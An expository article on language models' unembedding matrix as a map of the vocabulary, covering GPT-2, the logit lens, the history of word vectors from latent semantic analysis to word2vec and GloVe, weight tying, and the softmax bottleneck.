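# The output embedding matrix as a map of a language model's vocabulary, and the logit lens

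## How a language model turns a vector into a next word

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives every item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each item in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector, or list of numbers. The model computes another vector of the same length from the text, compares it with every row, and turns the results into probabilities. Some papers call the matrix the output embedding matrix, because its rows resemble the word vectors that researchers have computed from text since the 1990s. In those older vectors, words of similar meaning or grammar tend to lie close together, and the rows of the unembedding matrix might form the same kind of map. Since 2020 researchers have also applied the matrix to vectors from the middle of a model's computation to see which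 words those vectors would make most probable, a method called the logit lens.

The models described here are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. The first experiments with the logit lens used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its largest version has 48 layers and 1.542 billion weights. GPT-2 is tiny compared with the models of 2026, but it goes through the same steps.

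### From token to hidden state

GPT-2 works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) introduced the model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, built by byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges pieces that often appear next to each other. A frequent word ends up as one token and a rare one as several. For example, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows the name "Dursley" split into "D", "urs" and "ley". A map of the vocabulary therefore includes fragments like "urs", which mean nothing alone. Byte-pair encoding also tended to produce separate tokens for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so Radford and colleagues prevented letters from merging with punctuation. They still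 allowed merges with spaces, so a word with a space before it and the same word without one can be two tokens with two vectors.

Suppose the text is "She went home to feed the". For each token, the model looks up an input embedding, which in the largest GPT-2 is a vector of 1,600 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the first hidden state at that position, where a hidden state is the vector a model holds at one layer and one position in the text. At the last position, the first hidden state encodes only the token "the" and its position. By the final layer, the model has to turn it into a vector that gives high scores to tokens like "cat" and "dog".

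The layers do this by addition. Each one has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, such as the word "feed", and a feed-forward part, which works on the current position alone. Leaving out some details, Rai and colleagues write the step at layer l as

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the hidden state, a the output of the attention part and f the output of the feed-forward part. Neither part overwrites the vector. After 48 layers the final hidden state is the starting vector plus 96 updates. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream, and compare it to a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers to use unless one of them removes it.

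Elhage and colleagues explain why we should not expect the unembedding matrix to be the inverse of the embedding matrix, despite its name. A transformer with no layers embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If the second step were the exact inverse of the first, the model would predict that every token repeats itself. The best model of this kind would instead reproduce how often one token follows another, so "Barack" would give a high score to "Obama". An input embedding is useful for what its token implies about the text that follows, while a row of the unembedding matrix is useful for identifying the contexts in which its token comes next. GPT-2 nevertheless uses one matrix for both purposes, which is called weight tying.

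### From hidden state to probabilities

The last stretch of the computation fits in one formula:

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the final hidden state at the last position, a vector of 1,600 numbers, and norm is the final normalisation, which returns a vector of the same size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the numbers from each of them, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the division geometrically as bringing every vector to the same length, the square root of the number of dimensions. In GPT-2, the learned weights and constants therefore act on a vector of length 40, however large the residual stream has grown after 96 additions. Newer models such as Meta's Llama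 2 use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

The unembedding matrix, W_U, has 50,257 rows and 1,600 columns in the largest GPT-2. That is about 80 million numbers, or 5% of the model's weights. Each row is the output vector of one token. Multiplying the matrix by the normalised hidden state gives 50,257 scores, the logits, one per token. Logits can be any size and can be negative. The softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The output, p, is a list of 50,257 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

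The output matrix can be defined in two ways. The learned weights of the normalisation multiply each coordinate by a fixed number, and Elhage and colleagues point out that this multiplication can be moved into the matrix that comes next. The predictions stay the same, but the output vectors and the angles between them change, so anyone who measures distances between output vectors has to choose one version.

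### A vocabulary of three tokens

A model with two dimensions and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. Let the hidden state be (1, 0.5), and leave out the normalisation. (In two dimensions LayerNorm, before its learned adjustments, would turn almost every hidden state into either (1, −1) or (−1, 1), and there would be nothing left to look at.)

| Token | Output vector | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
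|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 1) | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.61 |
| dog | (1, 2) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
| the | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

Each logit is a dot product, calculated by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. For "cat" this is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The last column is the second-to-last column divided by its total, 19.94.

A dot product depends on both the angle between two vectors and their lengths. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, so "cat" and "dog" both have length √5, about 2.24, and "the" has length 1. The cosine removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by the product of the two lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for vectors at right angles, to −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. "Cat" and "dog" point in similar directions,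 with a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. "The" points away from both, and its cosine with "cat" is about −0.89.

Most studies of word vectors measure similarity by cosine because the dot product is biased by vector length, as Singh (2024) explains in the lecture slides *Natural Language Processing*. The model's logits keep that bias. Stretching "dog" from (1, 2) to (2, 4) leaves its cosine with every other vector unchanged, but doubles its logit to 4 and raises its probability to 0.81, well ahead of "cat". A map based only on cosines therefore leaves out vector length, which the model uses. The length of the hidden state affects the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Doubling the hidden state to (2, 1) doubles all the logits and raises the probability of "cat" from its original 0.61 to 0.73.

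The difference between two tokens' logits is the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between their output vectors. Here "cat" minus "dog" is (1, −1), and its dot product with the hidden state is 0.5. This is also the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Since e to the power 0.5 is about 1.65, "cat", with probability 0.61, is about 1.65 times as likely as "dog", with probability 0.37.

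### Why "cat" and "dog" might end up close together

The output vectors start as random numbers, with no information about which words are related, such as "cat" and "dog". Training adjusts them to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After each prediction, that token's vector moves in the direction of the (normalised) hidden state, by an amount proportional to 1 minus the token's predicted probability. Every other token's vector moves in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to its own predicted probability.

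Say the next word in the toy example turns out to be "dog". Then "dog" moves towards the hidden state with a weight of 0.63, while "cat" moves away with a weight of 0.61 and "the" with 0.02. At another point in the training text a similar sentence continues with "cat", and the pushes on the two animals reverse. On average they cancel once the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A token's output vector is thus a sort of sediment of the hidden states before which it appeared, or failed to appear. Two tokens that appear after the same hidden states collect similar sediment. (With weight tying the same vector also takes pushes from its role as an input, which muddies the picture.)

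Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) formalized this intuition in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They treated the hidden states as variables that training can set freely, and asked where the output vectors end up if training continues until the predictions cannot improve. Among tokens that do follow a given context, the gaps between logits settle at the logarithms of the frequency ratios, like the 0.5 above. A token that never follows the context has a correct probability of zero, which the softmax can approach but never reach, so training keeps lowering its logit without limit. In the long run, this largely determines the directions of the output vectors, and the frequencies hardly affect them.

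One can therefore use the text to predict the similarities between output vectors without training a model. The prediction uses a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. Each entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, minus the average of its column. According to Zhao and colleagues, the dot products between the rows of this table approximate, up to scale, the dot products between the output vectors. They checked this on a four-layer transformer with 128 dimensions, which they trained on simplified children's stories with 104 distinct tokens and about 400 distinct contexts. The pattern of similarities among the trained output vectors closely resembled the one computed from the text. The step from the theorem to this table is partly empirical, because it has been proved only for symmetric cases.

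A follow-up paper, *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025), shows the link to meaning using a small set of sentences written on the template "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", with attributes like "grows roots" and subjects like "dog", "cat", "trout" and "tulip". Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, split the table for this text into independent patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The strongest pattern separated animals from plants. The second roughly separated mammals from other animals, with "dog" and "cat" on one side and "trout" and "eagle" on the other. Word vectors from a model trained on these sentences clustered along the same lines. A related analysis, which uses a simpler measure of error, indicates that training picks up the stronger patterns first.

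This shows that next-token prediction can sort words by kind without anyone labelling the kinds, but it is weak evidence about GPT-2. The researchers wrote the organism sentences so that a word's category determines where it fits, and ordinary text is much less regular. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, while GPT-2 has about 31 tokens per dimension. Finally, it assumes training to the very end, but Radford and colleagues report that even their largest model still underfitted its training text.

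A more basic worry is that the argument predicts tokens will be close if they can fill the same gaps, even if their meanings differ. "Hot" and "cold" fill many of the same gaps, as do "Monday" and "Thursday". In the toy example, "the" may be far from "cat" purely because an article cannot go where a noun goes. A matrix could therefore map grammar very well without mapping meaning well. One of the two recurring questions in research on real models' unembedding matrices is how far they map meaning at all.

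Another question is whether the same matrix can be used to interpret a model's intermediate states. Every hidden state in GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, so the formula works on the state after layer 12 or layer 33 as well as the state after layer 48. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied it to intermediate states in *interpreting GPT* and named the method the logit lens. But the formula will rank all 50,257 tokens for any vector, including random noise, so a list of plausible words needs further evidence before it can be interpreted. Training compares only the final state with the output vectors. Elhage and colleagues also found that in large models the output vectors are concentrated in a fairly small share of the dimensions. This leaves most of the residual stream free for information that later layers use but that no output vector would pick up directly.

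## Word vectors from counts to word2vec, 1990 to 2016

The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that one can learn what a word means from the words around it. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, give the usual wording of this distributional hypothesis, which is that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. Word vectors depend on it. The hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as a context. It could be a whole document, the two words on either side or, for GPT-2, all of the text so far, and different choices make different words come out as similar.

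### Counting words in documents

The most direct way to use the hypothesis is to count words. Latent semantic analysis, which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990 as a method for searching documents, begins with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each document. Each entry records how often the word occurs in the document. Words that occur in the same documents have similar rows, so the rows could serve as word vectors. They would be poor ones, because each row has one number per document and nearly all are zero. Also, if one author writes "physician" and another writes "doctor", the rows for the two words may have nothing in common.

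Deerwester and colleagues therefore applied singular value decomposition, the technique that separated animals from plants in the organism sentences, and kept only the strongest patterns. Levy and Goldberg explain that, for any chosen number of dimensions, this gives the closest possible approximation to the original table, measured by squared error. Each word gets perhaps a few hundred numbers, one per pattern. "Physician" and "doctor" can now have similar numbers because both occur alongside "patient" and "hospital", even if they never share a document.

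### A language model that learns word vectors

Latent semantic analysis gives each word a vector but does not predict text. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) built a model to predict text and got word vectors as a by-product. They wanted to solve the problem that most word sequences in a new text never occur in the training text. The standard models of the time counted short sequences, usually of three words, so a training sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom was little help with a new sentence about a dog running in a room. If "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors, and the model computes its probabilities as a smooth function of the vectors, training on the first sentence also raises the probability of the second.

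The model looks up a vector of 30 to 100 numbers for each of the last few words, joins these vectors end to end, and passes them through a hidden layer to get one score per vocabulary word. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the word vectors together with the rest of the network. On the Brown corpus, about 1.2 million words of English, Bengio and colleagues reached a perplexity of 252 by averaging the network's predictions with those of a simple counting model. A perplexity of 252 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between 252 equally likely words. The best counting model reached 312. On 14 million words of news the gap was smaller, 109 against 117. Bengio and colleagues also tried fixed word vectors computed from co-occurrence counts, much as in latent semantic analysis, but these did not work.

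This network already had a second matrix with one row per word, which turned the hidden layer into scores and so served as the unembedding matrix. Bengio and colleagues used the name "feature vectors" only for the input side. They noted that the output layer made no use of similarities between words, and they experimented with a variant that also took the feature vector of the word to be predicted as input. With a vocabulary of 17,964 words, the output layer took about 99.7% of the arithmetic, and five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors.

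### Word2vec and its two vectors per word

A much simpler model is enough to learn word vectors alone. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) removed the hidden layer and learned vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The paper proposed two designs, both implemented in the word2vec software. The continuous bag-of-words design (CBOW) averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram predicts each of the surrounding words from the middle one.

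In skip-gram every word has two vectors. The model uses a word's centre vector when the word is in the middle, and its context vector when the word is a neighbour that the model has to predict. In the basic version, the probability of finding context word c near centre word w is

p(c | w) = exp(w · c) / Σ exp(w · c′)

where w and c also stand for the two vectors and the sum runs over the context vectors of the whole vocabulary. This is GPT-2's last step without the normalisation. The context vectors take the place of the unembedding matrix, and the centre vector takes the place of the hidden state, which here depends on one word only. A single vector per word would cause trouble, because the dot product of a vector with itself is always positive and tends to be large. The model would then expect most words to appear next to themselves.

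The sum in the denominator is the same expense that slowed down Bengio and colleagues, and the vocabulary had meanwhile grown to 692,000 words in the experiments of Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. They replaced the softmax with negative sampling, which turns prediction into a yes-or-no question: does this pair of words come from the text, or is it a fake? For every real pair (w, c), the procedure draws k random words n₁ to n_k and pairs each of them with w. Training then maximises

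log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · n_k)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns a dot product into the probability that the pair is real. The first term grows as w and c move towards each other, and the remaining terms grow as w and the random words move apart. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 random words per real pair for small training sets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw each word with a probability proportional to its frequency to the power of 3/4, so rare words turn up among the fakes somewhat more often than in the text. This worked clearly better than plain frequency. The model no longer estimates the probability of the next word, which does not matter to someone who will throw the model away and keep the vectors.

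### What the two matrices multiply to

The objective does not make it obvious what the vectors end up encoding. Levy and Goldberg worked this out for the dot product of a centre vector and a context vector. If the vectors have enough dimensions, the best value is

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of how often two words occur together to how often they would by chance. Linguists had used it for decades.

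Suppose a small text yields 1,000 pairs of a centre word and a context word. "Coffee" is the centre word in 40 of them, "cup" is the context word in 50, and 8 pairs have both. By chance we would expect 40 × 50 / 1,000 = 2 such pairs. The text has four times as many, so the PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39.

If k is 5, each of the 40 real pairs with "coffee" comes with five fakes, which makes 200 fakes. If we draw the fakes by plain frequency, as Levy and Goldberg assume, "cup" appears in 50 out of every 1,000, or 10 of the 200. The pair "coffee" and "cup" is then real 8 times and fake 10 times. The best estimate of the probability that it is real is 8/18, or 0.44. The dot product that gives this probability is ln(8/10), about −0.22, which matches the formula's ln 4 − ln 5. It is negative even though the two words occur together four times as often as chance, so a negative dot product alone doesn't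 show that two words rarely occur together. The shift by log k is the same for all pairs, so it doesn't change their order.

For two words that never occur together, the PMI is the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. (Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' theory of next-token prediction, the logit of a token that never follows a context falls without limit.) Finite vectors cannot match these values, and they have far too few dimensions to match all of the others. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words. With k = 1, the objective fell short of its best possible value by 31% at 100 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. Errors on frequent pairs add more to the training loss, so the approximation should be best for those pairs.

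If skip-gram only compresses a table of counts, the table itself might work as well. To test this, Levy and Goldberg subtracted log k from every PMI and set negative values to zero, which also removes the infinities. They used the table's rows as word vectors, both directly and after compressing the table with singular value decomposition. The best compressed table predicted people's judgments of word similarity slightly better than the best skip-gram vectors, with correlations of 0.69 against 0.67 on one standard set and 0.74 against 0.72 on another, so neural training seems to have added little to the counts for this task. On analogies of grammar, such as "good" to "best" as "smart" to "smartest", skip-gram was right 63% of the time and the best version of the table 47%. Levy and Goldberg suspect skip-gram did better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, and these questions depend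 on common words like "the" and "will".

The formula fixes the dot products between centre vectors and context vectors, but it does not fix those between two centre vectors, which matter for any map of the vocabulary. Doubling the first coordinate of every centre vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector would leave all the products w · c the same but change the angles between centre vectors. Levy and Goldberg found that two ways of splitting the same compressed table into word and context vectors, with identical products, gave word vectors of very different quality. They could not explain in theory why the more even split was better. They also knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar words similar vectors, although in practice it does.

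GloVe (short for Global Vectors), which Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014, works from the counts openly. It fits two vectors and two constants per pair of words, one constant for each word, so that

w · c + b(w) + b(c) ≈ log of the number of joint occurrences

For "coffee" and "cup" the target is ln 8, about 2.08. The constants can account for each word's own frequency. If they did so exactly, the dot product would again be the PMI of 1.39, but training can produce other values. GloVe weights each squared error by (count/100)^(3/4), capped at 1, so our pair would get a weight of 0.15. Pairs that never occur together get a weight of zero and don't affect training, whereas negative sampling pushes such words apart. GloVe then adds each word's two vectors to get one.

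### King, man and woman

Directions on the map might carry meaning, as distances do. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". If this works in general, the step from a male word to its female counterpart is roughly the same vector for every such pair, and the step from singular to plural is likewise consistent across nouns. The vectors came from the input weights of a recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time and carries a state forward, although people usually associate the example with word2vec.

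The PMI formula may explain why such arithmetic works for skip-gram. Adding or subtracting centre vectors adds or subtracts their scores with every context word. With "throne", "king" has a high score and "man" and "woman" have similar ones, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" still has a high score. With "beard", "king" and "man" might both score high and "woman" low, so the result is lower than the score for "king". The resulting scores resemble those of "queen" if royal men differ from royal women in the same way as other men differ from other women. Mikolov and colleagues explain sums similarly. Scores are logarithms of probabilities, so adding two vectors multiplies the probabilities, and only context words that are likely near both words remain likely. In their vectors, "Russia" plus "river" is close to "Volga River".

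To measure how general the effect is, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,000 questions about grammar, such as "good" is to "better" as "rough" is to what. With their best vectors, they answered 39.6% correctly, while guessing would succeed far less than 1% of the time. The best vectors from latent semantic analysis, computed from the same text, reached 16.5%. They tested meaning with a different task, ranking word pairs by how well they exemplify a relation. The correlation with the reference ranking was 0.275, which beat the previous record of 0.230 but is still low.

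Mikolov and colleagues introduced a larger test together with skip-gram, and it became the standard. It has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions. A semantic question might ask for the word that relates to Norway as Athens relates to Greece, and a syntactic question might ask for the past tense of a verb. Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms count as mistakes.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic |
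|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent language model | 640 | 320 million | 9% | 36% |
| Feed-forward language model | 640 | 320 million | 23% | 53% |
| CBOW | 640 | 320 million | 24% | 64% |
| Skip-gram | 640 | 320 million | 55% | 59% |
| Skip-gram with negative sampling, k = 15 | 300 | 1 billion | 58% | 63% |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66% | 65% |

The fifth row comes from the paper on negative sampling, and the others from the paper that introduced the test. The recurrent model is the kind that produced the "queen" example, yet its vectors scored only 9% on the semantic questions. The models in the first four rows were trained on the same text, and all did better on grammar than on meaning, though skip-gram only slightly.

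The label "semantic" also overstates what these questions test. *Words, Concepts, and the Geometry of Analogy* (2016) points out that most of them involve proper names. By the published counts, 8,363 of the 8,869 are about capitals, currencies, and American cities and their states, and the other 506 are about pairs like "boy" and "girl". A high semantic score is therefore mainly evidence that the vectors encode which places go together, and only weak evidence that they encode the meanings of ordinary words.

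### How much of the success is due to the offset

Mikolov and colleagues excluded the words in the question when they searched for the word nearest to the computed point. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that the method depends on this exclusion. He used skip-gram vectors and the standard test, and allowed the question words as answers. The nearest word to "king" − "man" + "woman" would then typically be "king" itself. Across the test, the word in the position of "king" was nearest in 93% of the questions, and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5%. The step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distance from "king" to most other words, so the computed point stays close to "king".

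Once "king" is excluded as an answer, its nearest neighbour has a good chance of being chosen, whatever the direction of the step. Linzen measured this by omitting the step and answering each question with the word closest to "king", or to the corresponding word in other questions. This gave the right answer for 70% of plurals. Even a step in the wrong direction gave the right answer for 45% of them. The same explanation fits an error in the examples published by Mikolov and colleagues. The analogy with "copper" and "Cu" should have produced the chemical symbol for uranium, but their vectors gave "plutonium".

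Reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 0.11 on average, although it should make no difference if the offsets are consistent, because the same offset can be followed backwards. For American cities and their states, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17. This happened because many cities belong to one state, and if the same offset led from each of them to "Illinois", all of the cities would have to be at the same point. But accuracy also fell for common capitals, from 0.90 to 0.53, even though a country has only one capital.

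These results weaken the evidence for consistent offsets but do not eliminate it. In the set of vectors that did best overall, the offset method scored 0.60, and the nearest neighbour alone scored about 0.24. The difference must come from the other two words in the question. The simple methods found superlatives especially hard, so the offset method's success there is better evidence of a real direction. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across categories, and the overall score hides most of this variation. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared the offsets with human judgements of how similar two relations are, and also found that offsets capture some relations much better than others. They argue that part of the problem comes from the geometry of vector spaces, so more training text would not solve that part.

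The definition of a context also mattered here. Linzen compared vectors trained on windows of two and ten words on either side. The narrow window was better at some inflections, scoring 0.70 against 0.44 for turning "decrease" into "decreases", while the wide window was better at matching cities with states, scoring 0.68 against 0.42.

### Centre vectors against context vectors

Nearly all of this work used only one of word2vec's two matrices. By default, the software saves the input vectors and discards the output vectors. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues kept both in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking* (2016). They trained CBOW on about 619 million Bing search queries. CBOW reverses the roles in skip-gram, taking the context words as input and predicting the centre word. They then looked up the nearest neighbours of a few words in three ways.

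| Comparison | Nearest to "yale" | Nearest to "seahawks" |
|---|---|---|
| Context vector with context vectors | harvard, nyu, cornell | 49ers, broncos, packers |
| Centre vector with centre vectors | uconn, harvard, tulane | broncos, 49ers, nfl |
| Context vector with centre vectors | faculty, alumni, orientation | highlights, jerseys, tshirts |

A word's neighbours within either matrix are mostly words of the same type, such as other universities or other football teams, while its neighbours in the other matrix are words on the same topic. We would expect this from the PMI formula, although Levy and Goldberg derived it for skip-gram. The product of an input vector and an output vector is high if the two words occur together, like "yale" and "faculty". Two vectors from the same matrix are similar if their words occur with the same other words, as "yale" and "harvard" do, even if few people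 type both into one query.

Mitra and colleagues then ranked documents by how close their words were to the words of a query. For documents that Bing had already retrieved, the comparison across matrices scored 47.9 on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, the comparison within the input matrix scored 46.4, and a standard formula based on word counts scored 44.8. Words on the same topic are thus slightly better evidence of what a document is about. When every document in the collection was a candidate, the comparison across matrices did far worse than the word counts, scoring 0.8 against 37.5. The vectors do not easily distinguish a document about the right subject from one about a similar subject, and for the query "cambridge", a passage about Oxford scored almost as high as a passage about Cambridge.

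The middle row of the table corresponds most closely to the unembedding matrix, because it compares the vectors of predicted words with each other. "Yale" has much the same kind of neighbours there as on the input side, so the matrix that word2vec discards also groups words by type. But a few lists of neighbours are weak evidence, and the ranking experiments did not test this comparison at scale.

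## The output matrix as a second set of word vectors, from 2016

A few lists of neighbours are too little evidence to show whether the matrix that word2vec discards is as good a map as the one it keeps. In *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, Press and Wolf (2016) compared the two kinds of matrix on standard tests, in both skip-gram and recurrent language models. Recurrent models, the usual language models before transformers, end with an unembedding matrix and a softmax, as GPT-2 does. Their recurrent models had two layers of LSTM units, which help a network carry information across many words. The small model had 200 units per layer and the large one had 1,500.

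### Input embeddings against output vectors

Each of the five tests is a list of word pairs that people have rated for how closely the words are related. Press and Wolf calculated the cosine between the two word vectors in each pair, and the rank correlation between the cosines and the ratings. The correlation is 1 if the cosines and ratings put the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table shows the results for skip-gram and the small recurrent model, both trained on text8, a sample of Wikipedia. In the last column, a single matrix is used as both the input and output embedding.

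| Test | Skip-gram, input | Skip-gram, output | Recurrent, input | Recurrent, output | Recurrent, tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLex-999 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Verb-143 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| MEN | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rare-Word | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

In skip-gram, the output vectors were almost as good as the input vectors. In the recurrent model, they were clearly better on four of the five tests, and on MEN and MTurk-771 they scored nearly twice as high. When Press and Wolf trained the small model on the Penn Treebank, roughly a million words of news, the output vectors scored higher than the input vectors on all five tests, although most scores were lower.

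The output matrix of a language model is still not a very good map of meaning. It scores 0.50 on MEN, while skip-gram trained on the same text scores 0.66. Every matrix scores low on SimLex-999, which comes closest to testing for similar meaning because its raters had to give low scores to words that are merely associated, like "coffee" and "cup".

Press and Wolf also compared the maps with each other by correlating the cosines of all pairs of words. Skip-gram's two matrices were largely similar, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation was only 0.13 for the small recurrent model and 0.16 for the large one, so a language model has two rather different maps of its vocabulary. The famous "queen" example came from the input weights of a recurrent model. On this evidence those weights are the worse map, although Press and Wolf did not test analogies.

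### One row per step, or all of them

Press and Wolf point out that training updates each row of the input matrix far less often than each row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose a recurrent model has just read "the" and the next word is "dog". In their analysis, this step changes only the row for "the" in the input matrix, but it changes every row of the unembedding matrix, because the vector for "dog" moves towards the hidden state and all the others move away from it. A word that occurs five times in the training text therefore gets five updates to its input embedding per pass, while its output vector changes at every step.

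This might explain why the output vectors are better, but I doubt that it is the full explanation.

Missing updates are probably not the main reason the LSTM's input vectors score lower than its output vectors. In skip-gram, too, a word's input vector changes only when the word is in the middle of the context window, yet the input vectors scored slightly higher there. Rare words should also suffer most from missing updates, but the gap on the Rare-Word test is among the smallest on both texts. Another likely cause is that two LSTM layers lie between the input embeddings and the model's scores for the next word. These layers can learn to treat two words alike even if the cosine of their embeddings is low. An output vector goes straight into a dot product with the hidden state, so two words that should get similar scores in every context need similar vectors.

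### Weight tying

If the output vectors are better, it makes sense for a model to use them for both input and output. With this weight tying, each row of the shared matrix gets updates from both roles. Every row gets an output update at each step, but only the row of the word just read also gets an input update. Press and Wolf therefore expected the tied matrix to resemble the output matrix of an untied model, and it did. In the large model, the similarities between its word vectors correlated at 0.77 with those in the separate output matrix and at 0.45 with those in the input matrix.

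Tying does not work in word2vec, because a word's dot product with itself, the square of its vector's length, would be too high. Training can lower it only by shortening the vector. Tying reduced the skip-gram model's score from 0.66 to 0.50 on MEN and from 0.41 to 0.12 on Verb-143. In a language model, the layers between the input and output embeddings remove this problem.

Tying also improved predictions. On the Penn Treebank, the large model's perplexity on new text fell from 78.4 to 74.3, and its size fell from 66 to 51 million weights. Its perplexity on the training text rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the tied model had memorised less. The small model's perplexity fell from 110.8 to 106.8 on BBC news but rose from 94.3 to 94.8 on film reviews. In a system that translates English into French, Press and Wolf used one matrix for the input words, the words already translated and the words to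 be predicted. This cut the model from 168 to 80 million weights without making the translations worse.

Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, arrived at tying from a different direction. Ordinary training gives a model no credit for predicting "cat" when the text continues with "dog". They added a second training target that gives partial credit to similar words:

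target = softmax(E e / τ)

Here E is the input embedding matrix, e is the input embedding of the correct word, and τ is the temperature, a number that flattens the probabilities when it is large. If "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings, "cat" gets a good share of the target probability when "dog" is correct. The model's prediction, softmax(W_U h / τ), has to match this target.

At high temperatures the exponentials in both formulas are almost linear, so matching the probabilities amounts to matching the logits, which means W_U h = E e for every training example. Under mild conditions, this requires W_U = E A for some square matrix A. The layers below could learn to multiply the hidden state by A, so W_U can be set equal to E from the start without loss.

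To check this, Inan and colleagues trained a small network on 20,000 words and measured the distance between the spaces that the two matrices span, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (orthogonal). With the new target alone, the distance was about 0.06. With ordinary training it was almost 1, about what two random matrices of this shape would give. So the argument explains why tying suits their target, but it does not show that ordinary training pulls the two matrices together. Tying still helped without the new target, lowering the perplexity of their largest network on the Penn Treebank from 72.6 to 69.0. Adding the target lowered it further to 68.5.

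Both papers used small collections of text, on which a network with tens of millions of weights easily overfits, so having fewer weights helps. GPT-2 still underfitted its training text, so tying the input and output matrices of a large model needs a different justification.

### The softmax bottleneck

Tied or not, the unembedding matrix has far fewer columns than rows, which limits what the model can express. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) consider a table of the model's logits, with a row for every context and a column for every token. Each entry is the dot product of a hidden state and an output vector. If these vectors have d dimensions, the table has a rank of at most d, so all its columns can be computed as fixed weighted sums of at most d of them. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which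 can raise the rank by at most 1. The largest GPT-2 uses vectors with 1,600 dimensions, so the log-probabilities of 1,601 suitably chosen tokens determine those of the other 48,656 in every context.

For example, if we add the token "mouse" to the toy vocabulary with the output vector (1.5, 1.5), halfway between "cat" at (2, 1) and "dog" at (1, 2), its logit is always the average of theirs. Its probability therefore always lies between theirs or equals both, so no hidden state can make "mouse" the single most likely next word, even after "The cat caught a". A model with 1,600 dimensions can more easily keep its tokens out of such positions, but it still cannot set all 50,257 probabilities independently.

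Whether this matters depends on how many independent patterns real language has. Yang and colleagues suspect there are very many, but could not prove it because nobody knows the true probabilities. They tested the idea with a model that computes 15 hidden states for each context, applies the softmax to each and averages the resulting probabilities. Because the averaging comes after the exponentials, the limit on the rank no longer applies. On the Penn Treebank, with 10,000 words, the table of log-probabilities had a rank of 400 for an ordinary model with 400 dimensions and 9,981 for the new model with 280 dimensions. The new model reached a perplexity of 54.4, compared with 57.3 for the best comparable model with one softmax.

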